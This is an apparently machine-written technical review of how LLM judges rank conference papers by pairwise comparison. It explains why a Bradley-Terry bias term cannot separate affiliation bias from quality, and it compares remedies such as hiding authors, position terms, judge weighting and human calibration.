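This example matches the ICLR 2024 figures closely, but it assumes that GPT-4o mini measures the same quality as human reviewers. If it did, its scores would correlate with theirs at about 0.65, but the actual correlation was 0.24. Its scores evidently depend heavily on factors that human reviewers weigh differently, so lower noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

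### Why the study cannot measure amplification

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's comparison-based ranking only with human decisions, so their results don't show whether comparisons amplify a preference for certain institutions. Testing that would require a second ranking based on the same model's ratings, which might have favoured the same institutions just as strongly. They had these ratings, but most papers scored 6 or 7, so there was no clear top 86 to examine. Soft ratings would have broken most of the ties.

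The study also has no metadata swap like the one Vasu and colleagues used, so it cannot show how a paper's rank would change if only its author's institution changed. Its results do show that removing names from the prompt does not guarantee an even spread of institutions among the top-ranked papers.

### Whether the order of the papers matters

Judges often favour whichever paper they read first. When Huang and Zhou asked GPT-4o mini to rate five papers in one prompt, it gave higher ratings to those listed earlier, even after they shuffled the order.

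For two smaller conferences, Zhang and colleagues had the judge compare every pair of papers in both orders. Their data included 198 papers from CoRL 2023, a robotics conference. They made 39,006 calls for it, which is exactly the 198 × 197 needed to compare every pair once in each order. The number of calls for EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference, also matches one comparison per pair in each order.

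For ICLR, they sampled pairs at random and report no separate check for order effects. Their definition of a pair includes both orders, so each paper probably came first in about half of its comparisons. Any remaining order effect would be small. If the judge favoured the first paper by 0.55 logits, as the models in Rozado's hiring study favoured the first CV, chance imbalances across 838 randomly ordered comparisons would typically shift a paper's score by about 0.02 logits. That is less than a third of the standard error from other random variation. These imbalances would also affect all institutions equally.

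A fixed order would be much worse. If the paper with the lower submission number always came first, the same preference would raise the first paper in the list by 0.55 logits and lower the last by as much. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, observed this kind of error with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its preference for the first paper affected the Bradley-Terry fit, so papers' ranks correlated with their identification numbers. After the researchers trained the model to compare papers, the correlation was no longer significant.

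### Later tests with other models

No later study appears to report how papers from different institutions fare in a ranking built from AI comparisons, but several test how well such rankings match human judgments.

Zheng and colleagues applied Zhang and colleagues' method to ICLR 2025 papers, using models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu. They also ran the reviewing part of AI Scientist, which rates papers one at a time, with models from the same companies. The table gives the correlation of each method with human scores.

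| Model's developer | Separate ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Zhipu | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The correlations for comparisons are close to the 0.24 and 0.27 that Zhang and colleagues found, so that result replicates with other models and newer papers. Comparisons did better than ratings with Google's model, worse with OpenAI's and equally well with Zhipu's, so the advantage over ratings does not replicate consistently.

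Training made a larger difference. Zheng and colleagues built their own system by training Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of papers with known human scores, which raised its correlation from 0.08 to 0.41. But a model trained on human scores can also learn any preference those scores contain for certain institutions.

*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* tests GPT-5-mini on 1,000 ICLR 2025 submissions. The judge made 20,000 comparisons, or 40 per paper, for about $120. The resulting ranking placed an accepted paper above a rejected one 71% of the time, compared with 65% at 5 comparisons per paper and 69% at 10. Most of the agreement with human decisions therefore comes from the first few comparisons, and hundreds more would probably add little. The ranking would only assign extra reviewers, so a bias would change how closely people examine a paper but would not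 directly decide whether it is accepted. The expected benefit is modest, at about 24 corrected decisions among 30,000 submissions.

Outside conferences, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a tournament between economics papers written by people and by AI systems. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite judges every pair twice, with the order swapped. The tournament uses TrueSkill, a rating system from multiplayer games, instead of Bradley-Terry. TrueSkill estimates a paper's strength and the uncertainty of that estimate. The leaderboard subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the strength, so if two papers have the same estimated strength, the one with fewer matches ranks lower. A paper can therefore lose places for a reason unrelated to its quality or the judge's preferences.

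Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, ranked proposals for time on neutron-scattering instruments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared every pair of proposals in each application round, and a Bradley-Terry model converted the comparisons into a ranking. Its correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across rounds.

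Ding and colleagues also checked whether highly ranked proposals led to more publications. On their measure, a random order would score about 0.5. For one instrument, the AI ranking scored 0.48 and the human ranking 0.47. They conclude that the AI ranking is no worse than the human one, which is true, but neither predicted publications better than chance.

They name institutional affiliation as a possible source of bias in human reviews but do not mention removing applicants' names or institutions before giving the proposals to the model. If the proposals contained these details, the model could have responded to them directly, which was much harder with the prompt that Zhang and colleagues used.

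## Removing the bias, and what comparisons alone cannot reveal

If a judge adds a constant bias to some papers' scores, the natural remedy is to add a bias term to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate it along with the scores. This works for some biases, such as a preference for whichever paper comes first. It fails for affiliation because each paper has only one, so we cannot tell from the comparisons whether a paper wins because of its university or its quality. The model still produces an estimate of the affiliation bias, but it depends on an assumption.

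### Why comparisons can't separate bias from quality

Let xᵢ be 1 if paper i has a famous affiliation and 0 if it does not. With a bias term, the model becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ + c(xᵢ − xⱼ))))

The proof by Xu, Zeng and colleagues takes one line. Raise the quality of every favoured paper by any amount δ, and lower c by the same amount. The lead inside the formula is then

(θᵢ + δxᵢ) − (θⱼ + δxⱼ) + (c − δ)(xᵢ − xⱼ) = θᵢ − θⱼ + c(xᵢ − xⱼ)

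which is what it was before. Every win probability stays the same, so no set of comparisons can favour one version over the other. For example, suppose paper A has a famous affiliation and B does not, and A wins 51.2% of their comparisons:

| Assumed bias, c | A's quality | B's quality | Better paper | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | A | 51.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | B | 51.2% |
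| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.55 | B | 51.2% |

The researchers confirmed this on real verdicts from four open models. They fixed c at a series of values spanning two logits and refitted everything else each time. The log-likelihood, which measures how well the fitted model explains the verdicts, changed by 0.0000 in all 48 sets of answers. The result was the same even in the largest sets, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

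Fitting programs nevertheless report a single value for c, because they penalize large scores and large biases. If λ is the strength of the penalty on scores, λ_b the strength of the penalty on the bias, N the number of papers and φ their apparent quality, the reported value is

c = λN × Cov(φ, x) / (λN × Var(x) + λ_b)

With the settings in the Moon experiment (30 answers, about half of them padded, λ = 1 and λ_b = 0.1), this is 99% of the difference in average apparent quality between the padded and plain answers. In effect, the correction treats the two groups as equally good and any difference between them as bias.

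### When the correction helps and when it hurts

In the Moon experiment the assumption was true, because the researchers had padded answers without regard to their accuracy. They tested fifteen judges and measured how many of the five best answers appeared in the top five. The correction helped five cheaper judges most:

| Judge | Sets of answers | Best answers found, ordinary fit | Best answers found, with bias term |
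|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 56% | 76% |

Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant. With five sets or fewer, the researchers' test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the gain.

Seven other judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five answers with or without the correction, though each judged only one to three sets. Their estimated biases ranged from 0.05 to 0.63 logits, so some favoured padding, but too weakly to displace the best answers. Of the remaining three, Phi-4 improved from 86% to 92%, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 93% to 87%, and a small coding model was too inaccurate for the correction to matter. In a simulation with an unbiased judge, adding the bias term lowered the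 figure from 86% to 79%, so the correction makes results worse when there is no bias to remove.

Correcting for a feature does more harm when the feature reflects real quality. On SummEval, the collection of news summaries, people tend to prefer longer summaries. When Xu, Zeng and colleagues treated length as a bias, the share of the best summaries that the ranking found fell from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, a collection of chatbot answers, the share of the best answers found fell from 58% to 52%.

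Affiliation could easily be a feature of this kind. Suppose that half of all papers come from famous universities and that these papers are better by 0.25 logits on average, with a quality spread, τ, of 0.5 logits within each group. If the judge also favours the famous group by 0.1 logits, the average gap in apparent quality is 0.35 logits. The correction subtracts nearly all of this gap, so a bias of 0.1 logits towards famous universities becomes one of about 0.25 logits against them. The share of cross-group pairs in the wrong order rises from 5.2% to nearly 14%.

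In simulations by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between the feature and quality reached a limit between 0.22 and 0.60. The limit was lowest, at 0.22, for the smallest bias they tried, 0.5 logits. In the example above, affiliation with a famous university has a correlation of 0.24 with quality, which is already above that limit. Affiliation biases are probably smaller than 0.5 logits, so the limit for them would be even lower.

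### Checking the correction against trusted labels

One way to test the assumption is to collect a few labeled comparisons, whose correct answers are known, and use the correction only if it agrees with those answers at least as well as the ordinary ranking does. Xu, Zeng and colleagues simulated this choice 6,000 times for each number of labeled comparisons.

| Trusted labels | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
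|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction used when it should be | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Correction used when it should not be | 2 of 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best answers found where padding was a bias | 67% | 70% | 73% | 76% | 74% |

The check rarely approves a harmful correction, but it often rejects a useful one. In the sets where padding was a bias, always applying the correction would have found 85% of the best answers, compared with 61% without it. The zero rates of harmful approval come from only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate could be as high as 6%.

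Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons, but later rankings of the same kind can reuse the result.

For affiliation, the labels should come from people who cannot see who wrote the papers, so that they do not reproduce the bias. A stronger language model is a doubtful choice, since all nine models in the audit by Vasu and colleagues favoured higher-ranked universities. Human reviewers can be biased too if they know who wrote a paper. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) cites an experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search, in which reviewers who saw the authors' details were 1.67 times as likely to recommend papers from top institutions.

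Forty labelled pairs would also be too few to tell whether the correction helps. If the bias is 0.2τ and the two groups are equally good, correcting it changes the order of only 5.6% of cross-group pairs, so forty pairs would include about two whose order changes.

### Entering the same paper under two affiliations

The proof depends on each paper having its own quality and only one value of the feature. It no longer applies if the judge sees two versions of the same content that differ only in the feature. Both versions have the same quality, so any lasting difference between their scores must come from the feature.

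Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested this by writing a plain and a padded version of each Moon answer. They analyzed the same verdicts twice, once as if the two versions were unrelated and once as if they had the same underlying quality. The table shows how much the log-likelihood changed as c varied within one logit of its estimate.

| Answers, each in two versions | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
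| Versions treated as unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Versions share one quality | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

A difference of 10.8 means the verdicts are about 49,000 times as probable under the best value of c as under the worst value in that range, so even eight answers were informative. A penalty on large scores still pulls the estimate towards zero, by an average of 0.09 logits when the penalty is weak and 0.66 when it is strong, so the penalty should be weak.

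In peer review, the same design would enter some papers twice, once with a famous university and once with a little-known one. The two versions never need to meet, which is useful because a judge that saw two identical papers side by side might recognize the test. Each version competes with ordinary papers, and the fit gives one a score of θ + c and the other a score of θ. The difference is c, whatever the paper's quality. If M papers each have two versions and each version has m evenly matched comparisons, the standard error of the average difference is about

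√(8/(mM))

With 80 papers and 40 comparisons per version, the standard error is 0.05 logits, so a bias of 0.1 logits would be twice that. The 6,400 comparisons would cost about $38 at the price per comparison in the GPT-5-mini ranking of ICLR papers. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of its verdicts should reduce the error further.

This result is in logits, unlike the win rate in a metadata swap, so dividing it by the quality spread gives an estimate of c/τ. The organizers could then subtract c from the score of every paper with a famous affiliation. If the bias varies between fields or between strong and weak papers, subtracting the average would leave some of it.

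However, anyone who can replace an author line can also delete it. The two-version design is therefore more useful for testing whether a judge is biased than for correcting a ranking, unless the judge must see the authors for some other reason.

### Hiding the authors

Deleting the author line gives every paper the same value of x, which removes the direct effect of the affiliation without anyone needing to estimate its size. Howell and colleagues recommend this over instructing the model to be fair. They point out that a language model's only input is the text it is given, so an organizer can check that the details are gone.

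The text itself may still identify the authors. When Howell and colleagues removed the names from ten published papers, GPT-4o mini could still tell who wrote six of them. The papers had appeared after its training data ended, but preprints and news coverage had circulated earlier. The model stopped recognizing the papers only after the researchers altered the titles and abstracts.

A model may also be able to guess authors it has not memorized. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors from the same field. The model chose correctly 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11%, which is below chance and too low to be a useful baseline. A judge ranking papers has no list of five candidates, and the experiment does not show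 that a guess about the author would affect the judge's verdict.

Some features of a paper also help certain authors without identifying them. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote ICLR 2026 papers in different styles and found that GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored more confidently worded versions higher than the originals. Making the English sound more or less native did not significantly change the scores. If authors at famous universities tend to write more confidently, this preference would favour them even in an anonymous ranking.

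Such effects are hard to interpret in human reviews. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) divided about 18,000 ICLR 2026 submissions by whether a public preprint could have revealed the authors to reviewers. Ratings rose with the authors' reputation in both groups, but more steeply in the group with such preprints. The rise in the other group could reflect better papers, recognizable authors or a favoured style, and the ratings alone do not show which. The study also gave AI reviewers the same manuscript with different author reputations. Ratings again rose with reputation, and paper quality could not explain the rise because the manuscript was the same.

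Editing the texts can remove some of these features. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarized 200 news articles and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a consistent winner. After the models revised each summary to within 10% of a target length, the longer one won only 57%. This reduction did not require a bias term. Editing a conference paper's style in the same way would be riskier, because a rewrite could change the paper's content.

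### Why position bias is different

We can estimate a judge's preference for the first or second paper from comparisons, because the same paper can appear in either position. If κ is the advantage of coming first, in logits, then the log-odds that the judge prefers paper i to paper j are θᵢ − θⱼ + κ when i comes first and θᵢ − θⱼ − κ when i comes second. The average of these two values is the difference in apparent quality, θᵢ − θⱼ, and half their difference is κ.

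In an earlier example, a judge preferred A with probability 0.80 when A came first and 0.40 when B did. These are 1.39 and −0.41 logits. A's lead is their average, 0.49, and the position effect κ is half their difference, 0.90. Without the position effect, A would win 62% of the time.

The position effect κ can be estimated without showing every pair in both orders. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that the comparisons need to link all the papers and contain at least one loop in which the position effects do not cancel. Three papers compared with each other are enough. If A comes before B, B before C, and A before C, then A's lead over B plus B's lead over C contains κ twice, while A's lead over C contains it once, so the difference is κ. This method relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that odds multiply, whereas showing a pair in both orders does not.

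Position effects are often large. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries and required the judge to pick one, the verdict changed in 24% to 53% of cases, depending on the judge and prompt layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often favoured the summary next to the original article. Letting the judge call a tie and having it reflect on each criterion first reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

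Position bias also depends on the task, so an estimate from one kind of text may not apply to another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second of two summaries. Among 908 pairs where order affected its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for only one. Yet Xu, Zeng and colleagues estimated almost no position bias for the same model in the Moon experiment.

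### What averaging both orders repairs

Averaging the results from the two orders cancels the advantage of coming first, but it also makes differences in quality look smaller. In the example above, the average of 0.60 corresponds to a lead of 0.41 logits instead of 0.49.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that for papers of similar quality, averaging multiplies the lead by about

1 − D²

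where D is the judge's chance of choosing the first of two equally good papers minus its chance of choosing the second. A judge that chooses the first one 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so the fitted leads shrink to 36% of their true size. The judge usually follows the order, and quality affects only the remaining verdicts.

If one judge compares every pair in both orders, this does not change the ranking, because the better paper still wins more often. The quality gaps and any affiliation bias shrink together, as they do with a noisier judge, so c/τ stays about the same. But with D = 0.8, the ranking needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to reach the same precision, even if the model includes a position term.

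Averaging also does not remove biases that come from the paper itself. In the Moon experiment, the share of best answers found was 61% with or without a majority vote across the two orders, because a padded answer keeps its advantage in either position. A paper with a famous affiliation would also keep its advantage.

### Giving some judges more weight

The shrinkage matters more when a ranking combines several judges, because some methods weight each judge by how sharply it seems to distinguish between texts. BT-σ, a method from Qian and colleagues, replaces the lead θᵢ − θⱼ with (θᵢ − θⱼ)/σₖ for judge k, so a judge with a smaller σₖ has more influence on the ranking. BT-σ estimates the scores and weights together, without human labels, but it needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

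With eight judges pooled on SummEval, BT-σ raised the correlation with human rankings from 49.4 for ordinary soft Bradley-Terry to 50.5. On Topical-Chat, the average rose from 58.5 to 59.8. These modest gains came mainly from giving less influence to judges that contradicted themselves.

If a judge favours famous universities by exactly the same amount in every comparison, its verdicts can still fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so BT-σ does not reduce the judge's weight for this bias. The combined ranking contains a weighted average of the judges' biases, and if they all favour the same universities, no set of positive weights can bring that average to zero. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by most judges may persist. Xu, Tan and colleagues, whose method also weights judges, leave shared biases to future work.

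The weights can also be too low for judges that favor one position. Liu and colleagues found that one model chose the first answer in more than 99% of swapped comparisons. Without a position term, such a judge appears unable to tell good answers from bad ones. Adding the term raised the estimated sensitivity of 14 of the 15 judges they could compare, including Llama 4 Scout, which rose from 0.36 to 0.67.

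On four datasets, the position term reduced the error in predicting the judges' verdicts by 14% to 23%. Much of that gain comes from predicting which position a judge will choose, so it overstates the improvement in the ranking. On MT-Bench, the term reversed the top two of six language models, putting GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1, as human voters did. It reduced the error in predicting individual human votes by only 1.5%.

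### Two other corrections from 2026

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimated several biases at once on MT-Bench. They report a position effect of −0.165, a preference for longer answers of 0.163 and a preference of 0.411 for models from the judge's own family. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they ordered about 10% of pairs differently. The study does not compare either ranking with human votes, so it does not show which is better.

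The estimates also rest on different evidence. Length varies among a single model's answers, so its effect can be estimated from the data. The printed confidence interval for the position effect, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, although the paper treats the effect as established. The paper gives no interval for the family effect. If GPT-4 was the only judge, as the description of the data suggests, each model is always either in its family or outside it, so the comparisons cannot separate the family effect from the model's quality. The result is also hard to interpret because a positive family effect should lower the corrected scores of GPT-4's relatives, but the paper says that these models received the largest upward corrections.

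Liu and colleagues prove a similar limit when all the judges and models belong to two families. A judge from a third family resolves the problem because it is related to neither side. Affiliation bias has no equally easy fix, since nobody can assume that a particular judge's ratings are unaffected by a famous university's name.

*DIAL*, the method from Cai and colleagues, adds human comparisons. It first removes position effects from the judges' verdicts, then finds the ranking that the judges share and adjusts it to match people's preferences. In tests with 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, its rankings agreed well with held-out human rankings even with few human labels. A ranking based on human labels alone needed 800 labels before its scores were reliably finite.

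The simplest version of *DIAL* multiplies all the shared scores by a single number, so it cannot remove an affiliation bias that the judges share. A more flexible version lets human comparisons change the shared ranking. When the researchers limited the judges' data to 2,000 verdicts, this version kept improving as they added human labels, while the simple one barely changed. The flexible version could therefore reduce a shared bias if there are enough human comparisons and the people making them cannot see who wrote the papers.

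### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it acts | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding author details | Control over the text the judge reads | Before the judge rates or compares | Topic, style and papers the judge recognizes |
| Making texts alike in length or style | A rewrite of every text | Before the judge rates or compares | Features that the rewrite does not change |
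| Bias term alone | A feature unrelated to true quality | Bradley-Terry fit | A new bias if the groups differ in quality |
| Bias term with trusted labels | Known answers from an unbiased source | Bradley-Terry fit | Biases too small to show in the labels |
| Same paper under two affiliations | Altered author lines and thousands of comparisons | Bradley-Terry fit | Differences in the bias from paper to paper |
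| Averaging both orders | Each pair in both orders | Conversion to wins and losses | Every bias that belongs to the paper |
| Position term | Orders that vary within pairs or around a loop | Bradley-Terry fit | Every bias that belongs to the paper |
| Weighting judges (BT-σ) | Several judges and their token probabilities | Bradley-Terry fit | Biases that the judges share |
| Calibrating to people (*DIAL*) | Human comparisons made without author details | Bradley-Terry fit | Shared biases, if human labels are few |
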